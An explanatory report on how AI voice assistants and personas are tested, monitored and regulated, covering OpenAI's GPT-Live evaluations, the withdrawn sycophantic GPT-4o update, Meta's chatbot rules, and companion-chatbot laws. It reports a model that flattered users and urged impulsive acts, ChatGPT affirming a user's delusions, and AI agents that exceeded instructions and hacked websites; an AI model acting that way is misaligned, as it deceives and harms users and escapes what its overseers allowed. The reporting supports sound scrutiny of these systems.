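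Scoring only the words misses qualities such as the breathiness that made some ElevenLabs voices seem seductive even with neutral text. OpenAI restricted erotic speech on the grounds that it may be more evocative than the same words in writing, but it enforced the restriction by running moderation software on transcripts. The main check on the sound itself was a program that compared the model's output with the approved preset voice and ended the conversation if the two didn't match. OpenAI had found in testing that, in rare cases, the model imitated the user's voice.

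### Real and synthetic audio

By July 2026, OpenAI had a score for emotional reliance in speech. For the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI built two sets of test prompts. One came from recordings of users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. The company picked difficult cases, in which its earlier voice models had not given ideal answers. It made the other by generating text about rare and borderline situations from its own safety policies and converting that text to speech.

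Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows the two categories closest to persona. The mini model is the default for free users.

| Category and type of audio | Earlier model | GPT-Live-1 | Earlier mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, real | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Emotional reliance, real | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sexual content, synthetic | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
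| Emotional reliance, synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

GPT-Live-1 improved a great deal on emotional reliance in tests with synthetic audio, but with real audio this was the only one of six categories in which it scored lower than its predecessor. OpenAI's explanation is that the synthetic prompts contain clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing. This is especially plausible for emotional reliance, because dependence on an assistant rarely shows in a single remark, so the real audio is the better guide to this risk.

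OpenAI reports that the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, which means only that chance could explain it. The company doesn't give the number of prompts, but it was probably below about 270, the point at which a fall of this size would be significant by the usual standard. With 200 prompts, the result would be compatible with anything from a 13-point decline to a 1-point improvement. The fall is more surprising because the prompts were chosen around the old model's weak answers, which should favor a new model with different weaknesses.

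### Why the score is not a rate of harm

OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that GPT-Live-1 mishandles 18 percent of emotional conversations, let alone that it harms 18 percent of its users.

The score also describes the reply, not its effect on the listener. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the text version of the test, in which a language model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The voice scores appear to work the same way. A user could become dependent on an assistant even if every reply passed, or be unaffected by a reply that failed.

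OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of a good reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model says it is there to add to the good things people give the user, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The wording is sensible, but spoken in a low, tender voice it might encourage the attachment it is meant to discourage, and a grader who saw only the transcript wouldn't hear the difference. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its graders heard GPT-Live's replies or read them.

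Even experts find it hard to judge ChatGPT's answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Clinicians who rated them agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Converting a test score into a rate of bad replies also requires knowing how often the situation comes up. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, about 300 in a million messages would show such signs, and if 18 percent of the replies to them broke the rules, that would make about 54 bad replies. The true number should be lower because ordinary messages are easier than the test cases, unless voice users are more attached than ChatGPT users in general, which the companion study with MIT gives some reason to suspect.

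OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a day after the GPT-Live card, describes a more direct way to forecast how its models will behave in ordinary use. The company sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted the violations. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. But it left out multimodal conversations (those that involve more than text), which presumably include voice.

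### Red teaming, live interruption and monitoring

Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, also tested GPT-Live in several languages. They started before the model had any safety training, to see what it would do by default, and did two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. The model followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation from the beginning, so the company focused on problems such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust.

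OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part or what they got the model to say. For GPT-4o, it did report using more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. Red teaming also suits some of these risks better than others. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a voice will produce sexual content, but can only guess whether its affectionate replies would make someone dependent after three months.

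The next safeguard works during the conversation. A text chatbot can hold back a reply until a filter has checked it, but a voice model starts speaking before it has worked out the whole reply. OpenAI's software therefore checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. It can steer the reply, cut it off, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

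How well this works depends on how much of an unsafe sentence people hear before the software steps in, and on how often it interrupts a harmless one. OpenAI gives no figures for either. In 2024 it did publish figures for the program that checked whether GPT-4o's voice matched the approved one, and about 4 percent of that program's alarms in English were false. GPT-4o's testers also saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and people talking over the model weakened its safeguards, and full-duplex models are designed to let people talk over them. GPT-Live's red teamers tested disturbances in the audio, but OpenAI has not published the results.

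After release, OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models. It says this lets it measure how common problems are and detect abuse. The card was written for launch day, so it includes no monitoring results.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews severe risks, also looked at the launch. It determined that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the company's "High" level in biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without help from other models. Those are now the only categories OpenAI tracks under its framework for severe risks. In 2024 the framework also included persuasion, so the company had GPT-4o talk politics with thousands of people. OpenAI reports no such experiment for GPT-Live.

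OpenAI also does not report testing whether a male or female voice, or a warm or formal persona, changes how users respond. It knows how to run such a test, since its staff helped design the MIT trial that compared an engaging voice with a neutral one. The red teamers did examine "child-coded voice", which could mean that either the user or the assistant sounds like a child. Callers may also hear combinations of voice and persona that did not exist during testing, because OpenAI did not open GPT-Live-1 to businesses until September.

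### The personality update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model became sycophantic. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trains models on, and people tend to reward agreement. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately.

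The update then went through the normal review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Before each launch, experienced staff also chat with the model at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, and it did not include OpenAI's ongoing research on emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response than to the staff's concerns, and released the update.

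OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

It then promised to change how it approves launches. It would formally treat personality, along with hallucination, deception and reliability, as a possible reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and user trials looked good. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle changes.

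### Has personality blocked a launch since?

OpenAI clearly added the sycophancy tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so a good result on a similar test was to be expected. Early trials with real users are more convincing, with sycophantic replies 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

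Emotional reliance took longer. GPT-5 launched without a test for it, and when OpenAI created one and ran it on the August version, the model scored 0.507. About half of its replies to these hard cases broke the policy. An update in October raised the score to 0.976, and the company made the test a standard part of its checks before release. (GPT-Live's 0.82 looks poor beside that, but the prompts were different, so the two scores aren't comparable.)

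A developer may release a model even after a test shows a decline. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as "more conversational" than the model before it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version. An early trial with real users also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model anyway, noting that it was still better than the August version and that the company was investigating.

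In simulated conversations with difficult users, the August 2026 update to ChatGPT lowered the share of acceptable replies about self-harm from 0.967 to 0.901, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The fall was statistically significant and tripled the share of failures. OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users. In April 2025, too, good results from users outweighed a warning, but those results showed only that people liked the model. The 2026 trials are much better evidence because they looked for bad replies directly, although bad replies about self-harm are rare enough that a small trial could miss an increase.

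OpenAI's review now covers personality and emotional reliance, and the company publishes results that make its models look worse. These launches give no evidence that it has held back a model because of its personality, but a blocked model wouldn't normally get a system card, so outsiders would probably never hear of one. It would help if OpenAI published the score at which it would delay a launch. It published no such score for GPT-5.1 or GPT-Live.

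### What Meta's reviewers approved

An assistant can score well on compliance with a policy and still behave harmfully if the policy allows it. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", were more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but allowed compliments on a child's attractiveness.

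According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company declined to share the revised rules.

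Several departments at Meta approved chatbot standards that allowed romantic replies to children, a rule the company disowned as soon as a reporter asked about it. Perhaps few of the approvers read all 200 pages, or each department assumed that another had thought about children. A tester who graded Meta's chatbots against these standards would have passed such a reply. Because Meta kept the rules private, nobody outside the company could object to them until they leaked.

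A court filing in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico alleges that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that the same filing indicates he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. Stone said the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selected information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. If the state is right, more testing would not have prevented the decision, because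 safety staff had already warned of the risk and Zuckerberg overruled them.

OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers, and in August 2026 it began publishing separate scores for users under 18. The new main model scored 0.971 on sexual content and 0.921 on emotional reliance, about the same as its predecessor. The GPT-Live card has no separate scores for teenagers.

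### What other developers have made public

Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Apple have explained some of their design choices, and xAI's approach is visible mainly in the companions it sells. These choices don't show what checks a voice must pass before release, so they can't be used to rank these companies against OpenAI. A developer may test its voices carefully and publish the results elsewhere or not at all. OpenAI's weak results are also easier to criticize than those of a company that publishes less.

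The table lists the checks at OpenAI and Meta, who makes them, and what the two companies have left undisclosed.

| What is checked | By whom | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live's replies to real and synthetic speech | OpenAI | Number of prompts, minimum score, whether graders heard the tone |
| GPT-Live's behavior under deliberate provocation | Red teamers inside and outside OpenAI | Number of testers, what they found |
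| Live voice conversations | OpenAI's software | Missed problems, false alarms, delay before it steps in |
| Voice conversations after release | OpenAI's monitoring and review systems | How common each problem is in speech |
| Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risk | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Whether the group discussed emotional reliance |
| Personality of new ChatGPT models | OpenAI's expert testers, automated tests and small user trials | Whether it has ever stopped a launch |
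| Effect of a voice's gender or persona on users | No test in the GPT-Live card | Whether OpenAI ran one privately |
| Rules on romantic chat for Meta's chatbots | Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff | The rules as revised in 2025 |

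## What does the law require of a voice or persona?

The US government has demanded much of the information that developers keep private about how they approve a persona. In September 2025, a few weeks after Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot standards, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the main US consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The companies had to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and they did not require any company to change a product.

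### What the FTC asked about characters

The FTC's template order, *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), defines a companion character as a "behavioral and communicative profile or persona" that governs how a product responds to users. It defines a companion product as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. ChatGPT fits that definition even when someone uses it only for help with a cover letter.

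The FTC asked each company how it decides which characters to offer, how it designs them and when it withdraws them. It requested documents on any design choice made to compete with other companies, and the rules for reviewing, testing and approving new characters. Companies also had to provide the system prompts of their 25 most popular characters in each age group and explain how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations. For each version of a product, they had to give the thresholds it was tested against and the job title of whoever approved its release.

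OpenAI's answers could therefore reveal whether it has a minimum score for emotional reliance, which its system cards leave out. None of the 23 questions is about a voice's gender, though one is about who determines a character's "communication style".

The companies had 45 days to answer, but the FTC appears to have published no findings. In August 2026, its page for the study, *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*, still listed only the orders. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years. Even a finished report may not identify which company did what, because the agency must present confidential business information in aggregate or anonymously.

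The FTC also confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) connects the investigation with AI agents that exceeded their instructions and hacked websites. The agency declined to give details, so there is no reason yet to think that the investigation covers voices or personas.

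### Is a general assistant a "companion"?

Binding American rules on personas come mainly from the states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force in December 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

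The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant that remembers its users and chats warmly with them probably qualifies. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also thinks a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered.

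California exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses", so a warm persona can disqualify a product. A speaker that sets timers in a flat voice is exempt, but it would probably lose the exemption if new software made it remember a user's divorce and ask about it tenderly.

New York's definition depends more on design. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a company must have designed the system to simulate a sustained human-like relationship in three ways:

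- It remembers past conversations and preferences to personalize the interaction.
- It asks emotional questions that nobody prompted.
- It keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

The law excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help, so an assistant that remembers everything but never asks how the user feels seems to fall outside it. Two companies could use the same model and voice, and only the one that wrote an inquisitive, caring persona would have to comply.

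A business's phone agent is usually exempt. California excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so Molly, the dental clinic's AI receptionist, could be as warm as the clinic liked. Hawaii is the only one of the twelve states without an exception for business chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues, but its law might not cover Molly either if the system keeps no memory of callers after they hang up.

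The definitions will get broader in 2027, when laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska will cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", unless an exception applies. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get state laws to exempt some of their main products.

### What the laws in force require

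New York requires an AI companion to tell users that they are not talking to a human. It must do so at the start of a conversation, though it need not repeat this opening notice more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) allows the notice to be spoken or written. New York also requires the companion to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

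California requires a notice that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Companies must publish their suicide-prevention procedure and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

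That last duty covers only images of sexually explicit conduct and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in it. An assistant that flirted with a 15-year-old in a breathy voice, without producing either, would not break this part of the law.

The penalties also differ. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, or about $5.5 million for a year of violations. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A company that neglected its duties to 100,000 teenagers could in theory owe $100 million, but each teenager would have to show an injury, and it would be hard to prove that a missing reminder caused one.

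### Rules on flirtation and flattery from 2027

The most detailed American rules on persona are in California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026. Most of its duties start on July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a user under 18:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
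- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going

A developer could paste much of this list into a system prompt. It covers several problems described earlier, such as Replika's practice of flirting and then offering a subscription. It appears to cover sound as well as words. A chatbot can simulate romantic interest with a sigh, so a company that checked only transcripts might not have taken reasonable measures.

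Companies will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and submit to independent audits. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance". It isn't clear whether a new default voice does that. A company could argue that the model gives the same answers in any voice, but the argument would be less convincing if the new voice came with a flirtatious persona.

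The law could also change what adults hear. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so a company that doesn't check ages would have to keep its assistant from simulating romance with anyone.

Adam's Law also seems to create a gap. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, it deletes California's current rules on how companions must treat known minors, but most of the replacements don't start until six months later. Unless another provision fills the gap, California will have fewer rules protecting minors who use companions in the first half of 2027 than it has now.

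Other states will have overlapping rules by then. Oregon will require companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington will require companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Both laws take effect on January 1, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

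The federal government could weaken these laws. A December 2025 presidential order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that such an order doesn't override state law as an act of Congress could, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The European Union: disclosure and harmful manipulation

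The EU's AI Act has no special rules for AI companions. The two provisions that matter most for a voice or persona now apply.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. The main ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

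Few voices would meet all these conditions. Suppose a flirtatious assistant persuades a man to buy a €10 subscription that he would otherwise have refused. It may well have manipulated him, but losing €10 is not a significant harm. If it persuaded an isolated widower to spend thousands of euros, a regulator would have a much better case. The regulator would still need evidence that the flirting impaired his judgment, and nobody has yet run a good experiment on that.

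Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to design systems that talk to people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It is probably obvious to someone who opens an app called an AI assistant, but less obvious to a patient who phones a clinic and hears a receptionist say "mhmm" at the right moments. More natural voices therefore make the exception harder to use. Companies must also mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect, though systems already on the market got extra time to meet this requirement.

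Businesses must also tell people when they use software to infer their emotions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. This duty may apply to an assistant that adapts its voice to the user's mood, such as by softening it when the user sounds shaky, even if nobody designed the assistant to detect emotions.

Older EU laws also apply. Consumer law prohibits aggressive sales practices, including undue influence. It may be a more practical way to stop a persona from using affection to sell things, because it doesn't require significant harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that Italy fined the companion company Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly over its age verification.

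### China: rules on emotional design

China has regulated emotional personas more directly than the EU. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on humanlike interactive services in December 2025 and took comments until late January. The final measures appear to have taken effect on July 15, 2026.

The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally in text, images, audio or video. It prohibited companies from designing a service to replace users' social relationships, control them psychologically or make them addicted. Under a rule like this, the aim of increasing engagement could itself be illegal, whereas an American company's internal memo about engagement might only be embarrassing in court.

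The draft also required companies to tell users that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and intervene when they showed signs of dependence. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Companies would have to pass a security assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Chinese regulators often revise a draft after comments, so a company would have to check these duties against the final text.

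### Does any law reach a female default?

No American, European or Chinese law seems to prohibit a company from making its default voice female. Equality laws protect people from worse treatment because of their sex, and a user who hears a female voice gets the same service as everyone else. UNESCO described a harm to women in general, in which people learn to see them as docile helpers, so it is hard to find an individual with a claim against a company such as Amazon. The EU's directive on equal treatment in goods and services also excludes the content of media and advertising.

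American consumer law doesn't fit much better. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A company could reply that anyone who dislikes the voice can change it in the settings. Many people never do, but the test is whether they reasonably could.

Some decisions related to the default voice are easier to challenge legally than the default itself. Britain's advertising code prohibits harmful gender stereotypes in advertisements, so it could apply to a commercial in which a man shouts orders at a fawning female assistant, but not to the assistant itself. A company that gave male customers a female voice because it raised more money from them would be treating customers differently by sex, which is legally riskier than giving everyone the same voice. Adam's Law will require companies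 to assess the risk of discrimination against children, but only discrimination that other laws already prohibit.

### Imitating a real person's voice

The law protects people whom listeners can identify by their voice, but nobody owns a general type of voice, such as a warm, husky female one. In the United States, the protection varies by state.

California's right-of-publicity statute covers the unauthorized use of a person's actual voice to sell something. In Bette Midler's 1988 case against Ford, a federal appeals court decided that the statute didn't cover imitations, but that Midler could sue under judge-made law because Ford had deliberately imitated her distinctive and widely known voice to sell cars. The company's intent therefore matters. An actor who happens to sound like a film star may work in her natural voice, but a company that hires her for the resemblance takes a legal risk.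 This is why the casting records were so important in the dispute over Sky.

Newer laws deal with imitation by software. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a recognizable voice whether the sound is real or simulated. Washington extended its personality rights law to realistic but deceptive AI audio and video in June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). China's civil code protects a person's voice much as it protects their image. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies had used her recordings to make and sell a synthetic voice without her permission.

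### One flirtatious assistant in five places

Suppose a company launches an assistant called Vesper in December 2026. It answers questions, drafts emails and remembers past conversations. The company labels the app as AI and allows anyone aged 13 or over to use it. The default voice is that of a breathy woman who teases users, compliments their looks and asks unprompted how they are feeling. The company made the voice from recordings of an actor who agreed to this use, so nobody has a likeness claim.

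| Place | Main duties in December 2026 | Limits on the flirting itself |
|---|---|---|
| California | Suicide procedure, published online; warning about minors; AI notice and break reminders for known minors | With known minors, no explicit images or direct urging to have sex |
| New York | Notice that Vesper isn't human at the start and every three hours; suicide procedure | None |
| Hawaii | AI notice; suicide procedure; extra protections for minors | Probably some with minors |
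| European Union | AI notice unless obvious; marking of synthetic audio | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| China, if the final rules follow the draft | AI notice; break reminders; intervention on signs of dependence; guardian's consent for minors | No design aimed at addiction or replacing relationships |

Vesper's default voice would undermine any argument by the company that Vesper is a productivity tool and therefore exempt in New York, because flirting and asking about feelings don't help users with their email. In California the argument would probably fail even without that voice, since Vesper can do much more than the exempt tasks.

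None of these laws prohibits Vesper from flirting with an adult who never asked for it. The FTC could act if the company deceived users, for instance by advertising that Vesper really loved them, and European consumer law could apply if the voice pressured them into buying a subscription. But a user who merely finds the compliments unpleasant would have to change the voice or delete the app.

The company will have to do more for teenagers in 2027, when bans on simulated romance with minors take effect in Oregon (January) and California (July). It could check ages and give users under 18 a different persona, or give everyone a persona that doesn't flirt by default. The second option is simpler, but California would still require the company to check the age of anyone who wanted to turn flirting back on.

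Changing Vesper's voice from female to male would not remove any of the duties in the table. Dropping its unprompted questions about feelings would probably take it outside New York's law, even if it stayed breathy and flirtatious.

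## Should these choices count as safety decisions?

The law leaves most decisions about an assistant like Vesper to the company that makes it, so a lot depends on how the company classifies them. A company that treats the voice as product design mainly needs to know whether users like it, but if it treats the voice as a safety matter, someone has to look for harm before release and may be able to stop the launch. Feminist critics add that a company could do well at both pleasing users and checking for harm and still overlook the people most affected.

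### The case for leaving it to users

In November 2025, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, argued for user choice in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She wrote that some people want blunt, neutral answers, others want empathy, and most want each at different times. In her view, no single default could suit all of its more than 800 million users, so OpenAI offered seven alternative styles, from "professional" to "cynical". She preferred millions of versions of ChatGPT to having OpenAI decide "what one version of intelligence should look or sound like".

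A company can't easily avoid this argument by offering no choice, because it still imposes a persona. A formal, even-tempered voice reflects someone's idea of good manners, and some users will find it cold.

Other defenders of choice appeal to the rights of adults. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, opposes lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' psychological distress. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that such suits would force companies to design for their most vulnerable users and treat everyone else as if they were on suicide watch. It says adulthood includes "the freedom to err". A users' petition, *We Deserve Connection*, asks OpenAI to restore the warmth of earlier versions for verified adults: "Safety is important — but so is autonomy."

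Simo accepts that preferences can mislead. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, which would clearly be a bad idea.

### The case for treating it as safety

OpenAI has also argued the opposite. After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it wrote that "personality and other behavioral issues should be launch blocking". In a later interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Sam Altman’s Vision For the Future!*, Altman said that setting ChatGPT's personality had probably affected the world more than anything else OpenAI had done. He said the whole field had studied personality less rigorously than the risk of someone making a new pathogen, and that he had not heard anyone explain convincingly how the world should think about the power of a default personality.

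*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) warns that humanlike chatbots could affirm false beliefs to stay agreeable, deepen distress or dependence, displace human relationships and weaken users' judgment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) advises developers to avoid "always warm, never critical" personas, because people may lose their tolerance for the friction in healthy relationships. A filter for banned content would miss such a persona, since each reply could be pleasant.

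Allan Brooks's case shows why this worries people. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada who had no record of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi and gradually became delusional as the conversation went on. Steven Adler, who once led safety work at OpenAI, read the transcript and judged that more than 80 percent of ChatGPT's messages should have been flagged for problems such as unwavering agreement or telling Brooks he was unique. One case can't show that the chatbot's manner caused the delusion, but Adler objected largely to that manner.

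### The case that the main harm is to equality

Strengers and Kennedy (2020) argue in *The Smart Wife* that designers modeled home assistants mainly on a white, middle-class, nurturing 1950s housewife. Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, contrasts Siri with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised doctors in a male voice, and sums up the message as "women serve and men instruct" (*Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse*, UTS, 2026).

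Vijeyarasa says assistants almost always default to a female voice, though Siri no longer does in American English. But the stereotype doesn't depend on one product's settings. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that when nobody specifies a speaker, speech generators tend to follow occupational stereotypes, for instance by giving a nurse a female voice. It classifies this as a representational harm, meaning one that reinforces a limiting idea about a group.

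A safety test on users could miss harm to other people. Suppose a manager gives orders to a female-voiced assistant for a year. He likes it, checks its answers and never becomes dependent on it, so every test of its effect on him finds nothing wrong. If the habit makes him curter with the women who work for him, it harms them, and they may never have used the assistant.

The argument is weakest on whether using a female voice assistant changes how people treat women. *Beyond the binary* (2024) cites a report that people treated female subordinates more harshly and impersonally after using "female" voice assistants. UNESCO lacked this kind of evidence, but a single report is weak support for a claim about millions of users. Vijeyarasa also cites a 2023 experiment in which 18 percent of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10 percent for a male one and 2 percent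 for a robot without a gender. That suggests that a female presentation attracts sexual talk, but not that users then treat women differently.

### Do small effects matter when millions of people use a voice?

Altman said he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behavior because they probably affect hundreds of millions of people (Fortune, 2025). At that scale, even a low rate of harm would affect many people.

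If a new default voice made one in a thousand users dependent on the assistant when the old voice would not have, and 150 million people used it each week, the change would make 150,000 people dependent.

At a rate of one in 1,000, the voice would affect 150,000 people, about the population of a fair-sized city, yet a trial with 1,000 participants would include only about one of them. The rate is made up, so the calculation isn't evidence about any real voice. At one in a million, the total would be 150 people, and if the voice has no effect, it would be zero. The starting figure of 150 million users is also too high, because OpenAI's count includes dictation.

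The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the new voice comforted two in every thousand users, all of them people with nobody else to talk to, a company that withheld it out of caution would deprive 300,000 people of that comfort. Reaching many people also doesn't make a choice a safety decision, since ChatGPT's font reaches at least as many people as its voice.

People who want these choices reviewed for safety need evidence that the choices affect users, and for now they have little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on the psychological and social effects of AI companions as mixed. It finds no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem.

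However, rare effects are very hard to detect. If 10 in 1,000 users would become dependent whatever voice they heard, and one voice raised that to 11, a trial would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a company with millions of users could. It would therefore be unfair to demand proof from outside critics without requiring the companies to look for these effects.

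### Does a menu make the choice the user's own?

Simo's argument works best if people use the options, but Altman doubts that they want to. In the Sozai interview, he said that almost no one wants to set sliders for how funny or nice ChatGPT should be, since people don't do that with their friends. If he is right, most people will keep the default personality OpenAI chose.

The company also decides how long an option stays available. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests that followed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers, in particular, saw the withdrawal as a violation of their professional autonomy. One had used the model as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports similar anger over the retirement of voice modes.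 People who defend a choice of personality on grounds of autonomy should therefore also want some limits on how suddenly companies can take a personality away.

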